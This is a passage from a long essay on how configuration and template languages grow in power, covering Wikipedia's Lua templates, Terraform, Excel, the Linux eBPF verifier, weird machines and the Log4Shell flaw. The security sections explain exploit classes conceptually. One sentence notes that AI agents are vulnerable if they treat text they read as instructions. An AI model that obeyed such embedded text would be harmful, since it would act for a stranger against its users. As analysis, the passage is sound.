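Lua reached Wikipedia's templates in March 2013. *Lua deployment* (2013), a set of slides from that month, gives speeds for the citation template, which it credits to Robert Rohde:

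| Version of the citation template | Citations per second | Time for a page with 300 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (the old template language) | 17 | 18 seconds |
| Lua | 100 | 3 seconds |

The page times in the second column may have been calculated from the first column rather than measured separately, since 300 citations at 17 per second take just under 18 seconds. Either way, the Lua version was about six times as fast. The slides also include a three-line Lua loop that counts from 1 to 8, followed by a mention of the template editors had built for the same kind of task.

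The old language's restrictions were no longer worth keeping. Conditionals, arithmetic and deep nesting already made templates hard to analyse, and the lack of loops made them slow and unreadable. With Lua, Wikipedia's engineers stopped limiting what the language could express and instead limited what a script could access and how many resources it could use. A script on Wikipedia can produce text for a page but can't open a network connection or read the server's files. According to Jarry1250, one of Lua's attractions was that administrators could easily cap its memory, so a careless or malicious script couldn't take down a server.

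Another reader, Jeff Kubina, predicted that the savings wouldn't last because templates would grow to provide more and better information until they used about as much processor time as before.

### Mail servers, cloud services and spreadsheets

Eric Allman wrote the mail program sendmail at Berkeley around 1980, when computer networks used different address formats. He wanted one compiled program to work at every site, so he put the rules for interpreting addresses in a configuration file, `sendmail.cf`. Each rule has a pattern and a replacement, and by default sendmail reapplies a rule until its pattern no longer matches the address. Repeated substitution is on Gwern's list of suspicious features, and a cyclic tag system needs little else. The file was so hard to write that administrators began generating it from another macro language. Komkoff (2024), in *Configuration Languages Are the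 Bane of Our Existence*, calls `sendmail.cf` an early sign that everybody ignored.

YAML, a popular format for configuring cloud software, is plain data without conditions or loops. A company that runs the same service in a test environment and in production needs two almost identical files, so engineers began to generate both from one template. Rickard's *Heptagon of Configuration* describes how such a template tends to gain blanks until almost every option in the file is one. The template then no longer saves any work, and somebody invents a domain-specific language, a small language built for one kind of task. Helm, a widely used tool for packaging cloud software, stops at the template stage. Its templates treat YAML as ordinary text, but indentation has meaning in YAML, so people writing them have to work out how many spaces to put in front of each inserted block.

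HashiCorp's Terraform reads a description of the servers and networks a customer wants and creates them. Customers could ask for five copies of a server, but Terraform told the copies apart by number, so removing the second name from a list of five could make it treat all the later servers as changed and rebuild them. In 2019 HashiCorp added expressions that loop over a list and a way to create one copy for each named item. It presented the loops as a replacement for the awkward workarounds customers had been using.

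In December 2020, Microsoft announced LAMBDA for Excel, which lets users name a formula and use it like a built-in function. The main reason was to make formulas reusable. People had been copying long formulas from cell to cell, and they had to learn a separate programming language to define their own functions. A function made with LAMBDA can also call itself, which Microsoft's researchers pointed out made Excel's formula language Turing-complete.

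Amazon's Step Functions service runs workflows that customers describe as a series of steps. Before November 2024, a workflow could branch or return to an earlier step, but if step 9 needed a value from step 1, all the steps in between usually had to pass it along. That month Amazon added variables, which any later step can read, and support for JSONata, an existing language for selecting and reshaping data. Amazon said customers would need less custom code and fewer steps that only moved data.

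All three companies gave convenience as their reason, but the additions differ in how much harder they make it to predict what a program will do. Terraform's loops go through a collection fixed before the loop starts, as in Karper's FOR language, so they always end. Excel's recursive functions have no such guarantee, although Excel stops them if they go too deep. Step Functions could already loop, so its new features mainly made existing kinds of workflow shorter. Terraform also has escape hatches, features that let a restricted language call something outside its own restrictions. One of them can run any command on the machine running Terraform, which matters far more than the loops to someone worried about what a Terraform file might do.

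### The configuration complexity clock

Hadlow (2012), in *The Configuration Complexity Clock*, describes the development of an imaginary business program as a trip around a clock face. At 12 o'clock, programmers write values such as the tax rate into the code. Rebuilding the program each time a value changes is a nuisance, so by 2 o'clock they have moved the values to a configuration file. By 4 or 5, the file has groups and hierarchies. At 6, the company buys or builds a "rules engine" with its own screens, hoping non-programmers will use it, but only a few developers ever understand it. Some conditions still don't fit the engine, so at 9 the team spends several months creating a domain-specific language.

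The new language works, but after some embarrassing mistakes, the team has to test and release its rules as carefully as any other code, without the editors and debuggers that ordinary languages have. This brings the team back to 12 o'clock, and someone remarks that they are hard-coding everything again, only in a much worse language.

Hadlow suggests leaving the values in the code and making it quicker to test and release. This would remove the original reason for moving them out, which was that changing the code took too long. It works less well when a program runs in many places at once. A reader, Graham Poulter, commented that if each data centre needs different values, hard-coding them means maintaining a separate version of the program for each.

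Another reader, Jonathan Gilbert, described a case that doesn't seem to move around the clock. FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, reads its settings from a file called `rc.conf`. Most lines look like plain data, such as `gateway_enable="YES"`, but the file is really a shell script, and one line in Gilbert's copy runs a separate program to work out a setting. He said this style had been standard for a very long time and showed no sign of progressing. That is understandable, because the file has always had a full programming language behind it. Beginners can ignore the language and experts can use it, so nobody needs to ask for a loop. However, an administrator can't safely run somebody else's `rc.conf` just to read its settings.

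In the 1990s, the programmer Philip Greenspun joked about part of this pattern. His "tenth rule" was that any sufficiently complicated C or Fortran program contains a slow, buggy and badly specified version of half of Common Lisp, a powerful and flexible language. The blog post about Wikipedia's templates extends the joke and claims that any sufficiently advanced system will contain a functional programming language. A reader objected that Greenspun meant Lisp's more advanced features, and that templates offered nothing like them.

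In 2006, Alex Papadimoulis introduced the term "inner-platform effect" on his website The Daily WTF to describe systems that designers make so customisable that they become poor copies of the platforms they run on. Typically, a programmer who wants users to be able to add any kind of field to a database stores the name, type and value of every field in one giant table. The database can then no longer check that a date is a date or search the fields efficiently, so the programmer has to write those features again. This problem arises because a designer tries to anticipate every request, whereas in Hadlow's story the requests arrive one at a time.

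None of these is a law. Greenspun's rule can't be disproved, because anyone can say that a program without a hidden Lisp wasn't complicated enough. Hadlow says he has never seen an organisation go all the way around his clock, though he has seen plenty get to 5, 6 or 7 o'clock and suffer for it.

### Why programs get longer in a restricted language

Users often ask for a loop because they want to stop writing the same line 200 times, not because they want to compute anything new. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, Veldhuizen's 2006 survey of what designers give up when they restrict a language, treats succinctness as separate from what a language can compute. One language is more succinct than another if it can do the same jobs with shorter programs.

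Suppose a language allows only programs that are tables listing the answer for each input, such as 1 for 0 and 2 for 1. A program that adds 1 to any number below a million takes a line or two in C but a million lines in this language. Raising the limit to ten million adds one character to the C program and makes the table ten times as long. In Veldhuizen's version of the example, the limit is 10^100, and the table would not fit in the observable universe.

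The table language is unusually poor, but even a better total language, such as FOR, can require far longer programs than Python. A 1967 proof by the computer scientist Manuel Blum shows that no computable function of a Python program's length, such as its square or 2 to the power of that length, limits how long the shortest equivalent FOR program can be.

His theorem applies to any total language that can express every finite table and whose programs a computer can recognise and run. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Then there is a program p in a general-purpose language with two properties:

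- Some program in the total language gives the same output as p on every input.
- Every such program is longer than f(|p|), where |p| is the length of p.

We can prove this with a version of the trick we used to show that FOR cannot interpret itself. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace it with a larger function that doesn't. We write a Python program that contains a number k and begins by listing every FOR program of at most f(k) characters. This list is finite, so let m be its length. If the input is a number i from 1 to m, the Python program runs the i-th FOR program on i and returns an answer different from that program's. For any other input, it returns 0.

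The Python program always finishes, because every FOR program it runs finishes. Its output differs from that of each FOR program on the list for at least one input, so no FOR program of f(k) characters or fewer can produce the same outputs. A longer one can, because the Python program outputs 0 on all but m inputs, and a FOR program can store those m answers in a table.

Making k ten times larger adds only one character to the Python program, so if k is large enough, the program is less than k characters long. Every equivalent FOR program has more than f(k) characters, and f(k) is at least f of the Python program's length, which completes the proof.

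Blum's theorem guarantees only that some programs become enormously longer when written in a restricted language. The program constructed in the proof has no practical use, and the theorem doesn't establish how often the programs people want grow as much. Veldhuizen says the practical loss depends on the kind of problem. People who sort their mail by subject line may never notice a loss, but people who format citations evidently did. AI agents can face a similar problem when they have to make hundreds of separate tool calls to do what a short program could do with a loop.

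Veldhuizen also proves that if a language includes only programs with some desirable property, such as always finishing, then rewriting a general program in that language, by steps that provably preserve its behaviour, is at least as hard as proving that the original program has the property. For example, to turn a Python loop into a FOR loop, we have to find, before the loop begins, a list that is certain to be long enough, which amounts to proving that the loop ends. If the property is undecidable, no automatic translator can rewrite every program that has it. A user may be sure that a script will finish and still find it hard to write in a form that the restricted language accepts.

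Designers can grant some requests for shorter programs without weakening a language's guarantees. In the regular expressions that programmers use, `[a-z]` means any lower-case letter. The basic theory of regular expressions has no general way to define such ranges, so Veldhuizen describes the notation as a limited escape into a slightly stronger language. But `[a-z]` always expands to an ordinary regular expression with 26 letters, so everything that is true of regular expressions still holds. However, Veldhuizen's regular expression for accepting any text with an even number of b's and an odd number of a's is a nearly unreadable string of nested brackets. A general-purpose program can do the same check in a few lines by tracking whether each count is odd or even, but a tool that accepted such programs would lose the guarantees that come with regular expressions.

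*Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a guide by Google engineers, recommends a larger version of the `[a-z]` approach. People may write their configuration in any language, however powerful, but the result should be static data, and the running system should read only that data. Tools can then check the data before it takes effect, or search it to find who uses a particular option. If the generating program loops forever, it hangs on the machine where someone is preparing the configuration, and the service keeps running. That machine may still hold sensitive files and passwords, so the generating program's permissions need limits too.

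A designer can also keep adding features to a total language without ever making it universal, which Veldhuizen calls "chasing" a property. Each version admits more programs, all of which still finish. But no language can include every computation that always finishes while excluding all those that don't. The trick in the proof of Blum's theorem, applied to all of a language's programs instead of a finite list, gives a computation that always finishes but that the language can't express. So each version leaves out some harmless program that a user could reasonably ask for. If a series of languages gradually took in all the safe programs, their definitions would also have to grow without limit.

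Designers can instead start with a universal language and gradually rule out unsafe programs, and the language's definition grows in that case too. Veldhuizen's example is C++, which began with powerful but weakly checked templates and was acquiring optional safety checks when he wrote.

### Languages that did not grow

TeX, Wikipedia's templates and `sendmail.cf` are well-known examples because they grew. Nobody has much reason to write about a configuration file that has held the same dozen settings for decades. Gwern's catalogue of universal systems has the same selection bias, and so do the comments under Hadlow's post, where several readers said they recognised the pattern from their own work. These examples can show how restricted languages grow, but not what share of them do.

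There is some evidence that this growth is avoidable. The maintainers of a few languages have turned down such requests for decades, and Knuth froze TeX while it was in wide use. Google's guide says that systems that start with many options may remove some as they mature. It also suggests ways to answer complaints without adding options. If many users dislike a default, the designers should improve it for everyone, and if only a few do, those few can override it by hand. Google's engineers report that they spent about a month reducing the questions that users of one internal service had to answer, and that the service was then widely adopted and needed little support. This is Google's account of its own success, but it at least shows that a narrow interface can be popular.

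A better test would start with languages chosen without regard to what became of them. A researcher could take every configuration and template language that came with a particular version of Linux in 2005, follow them for 20 years, and note when each one gained conditionals, loops, recursion, storage that can grow, or an escape hatch. Mailing lists and bug trackers would show what users asked for and what the maintainers refused. If requests drive growth, languages that received many should have grown more than languages of a similar age and purpose that received few. If most of the popular languages were still narrow after 20 years, the clock would describe bad luck or bad management more than a general tendency.

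The researcher would also have to decide how to count replacements. If a language's maintainers refuse every feature request and its users move to a more powerful language, the old language stays narrow, but the people who depended on its restrictions lose them. Wikipedia's switch to Lua was partly a replacement of this kind, and a study of only the old template language's features would have missed it.

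## How the Linux kernel's eBPF language grew, 2014 to 2026

eBPF is a language for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the processor, memory and network. The name stands for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter". The original BPF was a simple language for selecting network packets, and seccomp, a Linux feature that filters programs' requests to the kernel, still uses it. Linux developers introduced the extended version in 2014. Companies now use eBPF to route traffic, find performance problems, enforce security rules and decide which task a processor should run next.

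Every change to the Linux kernel is public and dated, so researchers have been able to count eBPF's features, its bugs and the lines of code needed to check its programs. But eBPF is only one language, and a very successful one, so using it as an example introduces the same selection bias as using TeX or Wikipedia's templates.

### Why the kernel checks each program

The older way to extend Linux is to load a kernel module, which can do anything the kernel can, so a simple programming error in one can crash the whole machine. With eBPF, a programmer writes in C or Rust, a compiler translates the program into eBPF's own instructions, and a part of the kernel called the verifier inspects those instructions before the program may run.

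According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is supposed to guarantee that a program uses only the memory it is allowed to use, treats each piece of data as the right type, releases any locks it takes, avoids errors such as dividing by zero, stays within the kernel's small stack, and finishes. The check is static and conservative, so the kernel refuses a program if the verifier can't establish all of this.

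The verifier checks the program without running it. For each register, a slot that holds one number, it tracks the range of possible values and which bits are certain. When the program branches, the verifier follows both paths and narrows the ranges on each. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a register holds a value between 5 and 15, and the program branches if the value is greater than 10. On that branch the range becomes 11 to 15. If the program then uses the register as a position in a 16-byte buffer, counting from 0, every possible position falls inside the buffer.

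Twenty branches in a row can produce about a million paths (2^20), so checking each one separately would take too long. If two paths reach the same instruction in equivalent states, the verifier checks what follows only once, a technique kernel developers call state pruning.

The ranges are simple enough to calculate quickly, but they don't record how two numbers are related. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position n and may use at most 800 − n bytes, so it can never go past the end. The verifier stores the second record's starting position and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It adds them, finds that the record might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program even though it is safe.

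### From no loops to loops with no stated end

At first the verifier rejected all loops to make sure that programs finished. Developers then allowed loops in stages. Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's main developers and maintainers, lists these stages in his 2024 slides, *Modernize BPF for the next 10 years*.

| Year | What programmers could use | Why the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No loops; the compiler writes out every pass in full | The program never goes back to an earlier instruction |
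| 2019 | Ordinary loops with a limit | The verifier follows the passes until the loop ends |
| 2021 | `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that repeats a piece of code | The kernel function counts the passes |
| 2023 | Iterators, which supply numbers or kernel objects one at a time | Every iterator must eventually run out |
| 2024 | `cond_break`, which marks a place where a loop can be cut short | The kernel can end the loop while the program runs |

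Writing out every pass of a 20-instruction loop that runs 100 times takes 2,000 instructions, almost half of what a program could contain in 2014. The bounded loops added in 2019 made programs shorter but didn't save the verifier much work, because it generally still had to go through the passes one by one. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* warns against looping over every byte of a packet that could be up to 65,535 bytes long, and suggests stopping after 100 bytes, which is usually enough. The verifier accepts a program written this way, but the program ignores everything after the first 100 bytes.

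`bpf_loop` allows about 8 million passes, and the verifier doesn't need to check each one. Iterators work similarly but look more like ordinary loops. The verifier checks both the case where the iterator has run out and the case where it supplies another item. If another pass would add nothing new to the ranges it tracks, any number of further passes is safe. This shows that the loop body is safe, but not that the loop ends. The verifier relies on a rule that every iterator must eventually stop, which the kernel code behind the iterator must follow.

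Until 2021, the verifier itself established that every program would end, first by rejecting loops and later by following each loop to its last iteration. With `bpf_loop` and iterators, it relies on other kernel code to ensure that the loop ends. With `cond_break`, the kernel can stop a loop that would otherwise run forever.

Isovalent, a company that develops eBPF software, used a different feature, timers, to show that eBPF is Turing-complete. At the KubeCon conference in Paris, its engineers demonstrated Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110. Their eBPF program calculates one generation, stores the grid, and sets a timer to start the next calculation two seconds later. Each run is short and passes the verifier, but the runs can continue indefinitely.

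The stored grid is finite, as is the storage in every practical demonstration. Even so, the demonstration shows that the verifier has only ever guaranteed that each run soon returns the processor to the kernel, not that the larger computation will ever finish.

*Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years* (Alden, June 2024) reports on the talk that went with Starovoitov's slides. Starovoitov said that, contrary to popular belief, eBPF was already Turing-complete. He proposed to demonstrate this by writing an eBPF interpreter in eBPF. He thought the interpreter needed only one more feature, a way to jump to an address chosen while the program runs. Such an interpreter would be significant because Karper proved that FOR, a total language with similar building blocks, can't fully interpret itself. An eBPF interpreter that used `cond_break` would not contradict this result because the kernel could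 cut it off before it finished.

### From 4,096 instructions to a million

In 2014 an eBPF program could contain at most 4,096 instructions. The verifier also rejected any program that required it to check more than 32,768 instructions, counted across all the paths it followed. According to Cilium's *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021), developers raised the verifier's limit to about 64,000, then 96,000, then 128,000. In 2019 they raised it to a million and removed the 4,096-instruction limit for privileged users, such as administrators.

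Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, explained that users had already found ways around the old limit. Some split one program into a chain of up to 32. Others used software that compiled a program to do as much work as possible, then reduced the work until the kernel accepted it. The limits also confused people, because a program with only a few hundred instructions could have so many paths that the verifier rejected it. Sometimes adding instructions to a rejected program made the verifier accept it.

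Starovoitov could raise the limit because the verifier had become much faster and could now check a million instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine. The limit on checking mainly stopped the verifier from tying up the kernel, so raising it gave up little of that protection. The higher limit allowed much larger programs, which gave people reasons to ask for more features.

Five years later, the limit of a million checked instructions was too low for some programs. In his 2024 slides, Starovoitov warned that any change to the verifier or a compiler can push a program over the limit, which makes it harder to upgrade the kernel. He described programs that needed 100,000 checked instructions as already in a "danger zone". One of his proposals was to let the verifier continue past a million if it was still making progress.

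In 2026 the verifier still checked ordinary loops one pass at a time. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, writes that nested loops can reach the limit even with a modest number of passes. He is testing a version that first works out how each register changes between passes. If a counter goes up by 1 and stops at 1,000, the verifier can check the loop for all values from 0 to 999 at once, so it needs two visits instead of 1,000.

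Zingerman tried this on 6,705 programs. Of the 382 for which the verifier had to check more than 10,000 instructions, 89 needed less than half as many checks as before. But 38 programs that the existing verifier accepted no longer passed. He presented these results as preliminary and is still investigating the failures. They show why the verifier is difficult to improve, since a change that helps it analyze most loops can make it reject programs that people already use.

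### A larger verifier and more ways around it

A new language feature usually needs new code in the verifier. *SoK*, a survey of memory safety in eBPF by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, reports that the verifier had more than 22,000 lines of code in 2024's Linux 6.11, or 11 times as many as in its first version. Support for iterator loops alone added 595 lines in 2023.

*state pruning timeline* (2026) lists more than 50 changes to state pruning between 2014 and 2025. Some made the verifier faster, and others corrected mistakes or supported new features. In 2021, for example, developers added `bpf_loop`, which repeats a function that the programmer supplies. The verifier did not cover all the repetitions of such functions until developers corrected it in 2023.

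The verifier checks only the eBPF program itself, not the helpers it calls. Helpers are ordinary kernel functions that let the program look up stored data, read certain kernel records or send a message to another program, so they determine much of its authority. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 and found that developers were adding about 50 every two years.

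Helpers vary widely in how much kernel code they can run. One that returns the current process's ID calls no other kernel functions, while the largest can lead to calls to more than 4,800. About a third of all helpers can reach at least 500 other kernel functions. The verifier checks how a program calls a helper but doesn't analyse the code that runs as a result.

Jia, Sahu and colleagues argue that helpers have become escape hatches. If an algorithm is too complicated for the verifier, developers can put it in a helper instead of writing it in eBPF. The programmer still has to work within the verifier's restrictions, but the complicated part runs without the verifier's protection. The researchers report that programs that pass the verifier can use helpers to break all of its main guarantees, including the guarantee that every program finishes.

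They also searched the kernel's records for security-related bug fixes in 2021 and 2022 and confirmed 40 by hand:

| Class of bug | In the verifier | In helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a permitted block of memory | 6 | 1 |
| Leak of a kernel memory address | 5 | 0 |
| Use of a null pointer, an address that points to nothing | 1 | 6 |
| All others | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

These numbers support only part of the argument. Helpers clearly have bugs that a perfect verifier wouldn't catch, but the verifier had more bugs, including nearly all the out-of-bounds accesses and every address leak. Huang and colleagues also explain that helpers generally don't check whether a program is using them safely, because they rely on the verifier to have done so. If the verifier accepts an unsafe program, a helper that works as intended can damage kernel memory.

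More recent counts are higher but harder to interpret. According to Huang and colleagues, an automated testing system has found 325 memory-related bugs in eBPF since 2016, and more than half date from 2023 or later. The increase could mean that eBPF became less safe, or that it grew and people tested it more thoroughly.

By 2024 the developers had decided to stop adding helpers. They switched to kfuncs, kernel functions that eBPF programs can call but that developers can change or remove later. Starovoitov counted 164 kfuncs and 211 helpers. His helper count is lower than the 2023 figure, probably because the two counts used different methods. Kfuncs make it easier for developers to correct a bad decision, but the number of functions that eBPF programs can call kept growing. Kernel modules can also define their own kfuncs.

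Starovoitov also wanted to escape what he called in his slides a "never ending race to add algorithms". Developers had built arrays, hash tables, trees and linked lists into the kernel, one after another, because eBPF programs couldn't create them. In 2024 eBPF gained arenas, areas of memory where a program can build its own data structures. Together with `cond_break`, arenas let programmers write hash tables and text-matching tools in eBPF itself.

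Although Jia, Sahu and colleagues are much more critical of eBPF, they had also argued that a more expressive language would need fewer helpers. This makes sense for security, because an algorithm that runs inside an arena adds expressive power but little authority, whereas a new helper may add both. However, "not everything can be done statically," as Starovoitov put it (quoted by Alden), so the kernel has to monitor arenas and open-ended loops as the program runs.

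Some readers of Alden's article thought this defeated the purpose of eBPF. One said the developers had abandoned all their original reasons for it and should switch to WebAssembly, a general-purpose format for running programs in a sandbox. Others replied that the verifier still checked how programs used memory addresses, which WebAssembly did not do in the same way, and that replacing eBPF throughout the kernel would be an enormous job.

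### Competing ways to make eBPF safe

The most direct response is to improve the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues studied a class of faults that had persisted in the kernel for more than three years. The verifier sometimes follows a branch that the program can never take, and its records about a register then contradict each other. For example, the recorded range might be 0 to 10 while the known bits give a value of exactly 15. The verifier discarded the recorded range and continued down the impossible branch instead of abandoning it. This could make it reject a safe program. In one case, valid networking programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections.

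Contradictions can be hard to spot. Suppose the range is 5 to 11 and the known bits allow only 4 or 12. The range 5 to 11 overlaps with 4 to 12, so comparing their endpoints doesn't reveal the contradiction. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised an operation that finds the next number after 5 that the bits allow, which is 12. Since 12 is greater than 11, no number satisfies both conditions and the verifier can drop the branch. They proved the operation correct, and Linux has adopted it. Their full check made verification about 1.5% slower on average.

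A second approach keeps the verifier but lets programmers supply a proof when it can't establish that an operation is safe. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof must show that n + (800 − n) can't be greater than 800. The verifier can't establish this itself because it tracks n and 800 − n separately. In the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the kernel lists the conditions that hold on the execution path and adds the claim that the safety check fails. Software outside the kernel then tries to prove that these can't all be true. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

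Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is comparatively simple, so the kernel can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Cai and colleagues report that this method has allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. But the proof checker has to be correct. While preparing to verify BCF's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, they found 13 bugs, including invalid rules, steps it never checked, and memory errors. Some of the bugs could lead the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

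Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, was proved correct using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In tests, Keel accepted every valid proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 that BCF's checker wrongly rejected, and it was 1.3 times as fast. Keel guarantees that a proof it accepts establishes the statement the kernel requested. The verifier must still request the right statement, and the proof of Keel's correctness still doesn't cover the helpers.

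Rex, a system from 2025, removed the verifier. Programmers write in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. While a Rex program runs, the kernel checks how much stack it is using, and a timer ends it if it takes too long. The program might be holding a lock that the rest of the kernel needs, so Rex keeps track of such resources and releases them before it stops the program.

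Rex's main attraction is convenience. Its developers examined 72 changes that programmers had made to safe eBPF programs just to get them past the verifier. In 27, the programmers had split up or simplified programs that exceeded the verifier's limits, and in 22 they had rewritten code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could check. Programmers had to divide one storage program into seven parts when it needed only two.

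With Rex, users have to trust the Rust compiler and the code that monitors programs as they run. Rex also wraps many existing helpers in a safer interface, which should prevent programs from misusing them but won't fix bugs inside them. The approaches could be combined. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of memory operations in the public eBPF programs they studied could not be proved safe in advance, so runtime checks might be needed in only a few places.

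Linux has also restricted who can load eBPF programs. Developers added a setting that bars unprivileged users from eBPF completely, because new variants of Spectre, a type of attack that extracts secrets through side effects of how processors work, kept appearing (LWN, quoted in a 2024 comment by the reader stefanlasiewski on *BPF and security*). Jia, Sahu and colleagues say the kernel community has even rejected new uses that would let unprivileged users load programs. On systems that still let these users load programs, the old limit of 4,096 instructions applies.

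Limiting who may use the language is probably the most effective protection against an attacker with an ordinary account, because it works even if the verifier and helpers are full of undiscovered bugs. It doesn't reduce what the language can express. The kernel's developers originally hoped to run programs from people they didn't trust, but with this restriction the verifier now mainly protects administrators from mistakes in programs they have chosen to load.

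## What attackers gained from unexpected expressiveness

An administrator normally chooses which eBPF programs to load, but most software reads text, images and documents from strangers. If one of these formats can express more than its designers intended, a stranger can write a program in that format and send it to someone else's computer.

Unexpected expressiveness can give an attacker computation, authority, or both. Computation lets an attack adapt to its target. Suppose an attack has to change a number in memory, and the computer stores that number at one of 65,536 positions, chosen at random each time the software starts. A fixed guess succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts and may crash the software the rest of the time. If the attacker's file can make the software search memory and compare values, the attack can find the number before changing it. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* gives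 this as a reason to take accidental universality seriously. Many flaws would be hard to exploit blindly, but a hidden program can compute the steps it needs and succeed each time.

An interface can be dangerous because of the authority it has, even if it allows no computation, as with the web page whose only button wires $50,000. Software that reads a stranger's file can often open other files, use the network or start programs, and an attack may need to trigger only one of those actions.

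### Input as a program

In 2011 Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina published *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, an early statement of what they called language-theoretic security. They argued that input is a program for whatever software reads it. An image file, for example, contains instructions for how wide to make the picture, which colours to use and which rows to repeat, and the decoder carries them out.

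They concluded that programmers should define exactly which inputs are valid, and that software should check a whole input against that definition before acting on any of it. Much software checks one piece, acts on it, and then checks the next. By the time it finds something invalid, it has already acted on the earlier pieces.

A complete check is possible only if the input language is simple enough. A program can check a postcode by reading it once with a small, fixed amount of memory. To check that brackets match, it also needs a stack. If the only way to validate an input is to run it as a program in a Turing-complete language, no check can always be right, because of the halting problem. Designers should therefore choose the simplest input language that does the job, as Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also advise in their rule of least power.

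Sassaman and colleagues also worried about two programs that read the same input differently. If a virus scanner and a mail program disagree about where an attachment begins, the scanner may approve one piece of data while the mail program opens another. For simple formats, a procedure can decide whether two definitions allow the same inputs. For more complicated formats, including some that need only a stack to parse, the question is undecidable.

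### Weird machines

Bratus and other researchers use the term *weird machine* for an unintended computer that an attacker finds inside a target and programs with crafted input. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term originally described the most advanced attacks of the time, which used this method.

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) uses a common attack on websites as an example. A site is meant to take a customer's number and show that customer's record. It builds its database query by joining pieces of text, so a visitor who types part of a query instead of a number can make the database return every customer's record. No number could have had this effect on the query the programmer had in mind. The attack uses the site's ordinary authority to read the database and needs hardly any computation. AI agents have a similar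 weakness if they treat text they are reading as instructions.

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a more general account. The designer has an intended machine in mind, with certain states and rules for moving between them, and the programmer writes software that imitates it on a real computer. A weird state is any arrangement of the computer's memory that neither represents a state of the intended machine nor occurs briefly on the way from one such state to the next.

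A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the software into a weird state. The software usually doesn't detect this and keeps applying operations that make sense only in the intended states. The attacker's further inputs determine which operations it applies, so they act as instructions for a machine that nobody designed. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

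Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, each a 32-bit number. Anyone who sends the right password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Someone who doesn't know a password should be able to do no better than guess, with about a one in 4.3 billion chance per attempt. He wrote the server in two ways and imagined an attacker who could pause it once and flip any single bit in its memory outside a few protected cells.

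In one version of the server, each record contains the address of the next. If one bit of an address flips, the server misreads where a record begins, and the attacker can then extract another user's secret with a few ordinary requests. The other version keeps the records in a plain table with no addresses. Dullien proved that a flipped bit there helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary requests would. If the attacker uses them all to guess, the chance of success rises by about 1 in 430,000.

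The two servers do the same job and accept the same inputs, which are just pairs of numbers. A simple input language is therefore not enough for security, because how the software stores its data also matters. The successful attack doesn't need a universal machine either. Dullien thinks his definition fits real attacks better than the popular approach of proving a weird machine Turing-complete, because an attacker needs only one program that breaks the rules.

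He also warns that it is very hard to show that a flaw in a large system is harmless. Experts dismissed bugs in the mail program Sendmail and the Apache web server as impossible to exploit, but attackers exploited them. He prefers defences that detect a corrupted state and stop the software. Blocking one technique is like banning one programming idiom, since an attacker who finds a substitute can reuse it.

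Paykin and colleagues define weird machines by what an attack achieves instead of by the states it passes through. An attack counts if no valid program in the original programming language could have produced the same behaviour. Oddly, using a memory error to print a password written into the source code may not count, because another valid program could have printed it. But making software run out of memory can count if the language promises unlimited memory.

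### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java applications use to record events such as logins and errors. Its configuration file can contain lookups, which are placeholders that Log4j replaces with values such as the version of Java. In July 2013 a user named Woonsan Ko asked for a lookup that could get values from JNDI, a Java service that finds data and software objects by name, sometimes on other computers. Ko wanted to keep a separate log file for each web application and wrote in *JNDI Lookup plugin support* that it would be "really convenient" if the configuration could use JNDI to identify the running application.

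*Lookup support for JNDI resources?* (Ko, 2013) requested the feature on a mailing list, and the maintainer Ralph Goers replied that it should be easy to add and that a patch would be great. Ko supplied one, and the team accepted it on 18 July, a day after Goers's reply.

Ko had asked only for lookups in the configuration, but Log4j also expanded lookups in the messages it recorded. The chair of Apache's logging project explained in *What if Log4Shell were to happen today* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, that Log4j inserted the message into the log line before searching the line for lookups. Developers often log what visitors send them, so a visitor could make Log4j carry out a lookup by including it in that text. The team noticed this in 2014 but classified it as a feature and kept it in case somebody was using it.

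JNDI made this dangerous because Java could use it to fetch code from another computer and run it. Anyone who could get text into a log could direct the lookup to their own server and take control of the application. The attacker didn't need a password or a user to click on anything. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

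The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the US government's account of what followed. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Log4j's developers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, and details were circulating by 9 December, a day before Apache released the fixed version. Five days after the public disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

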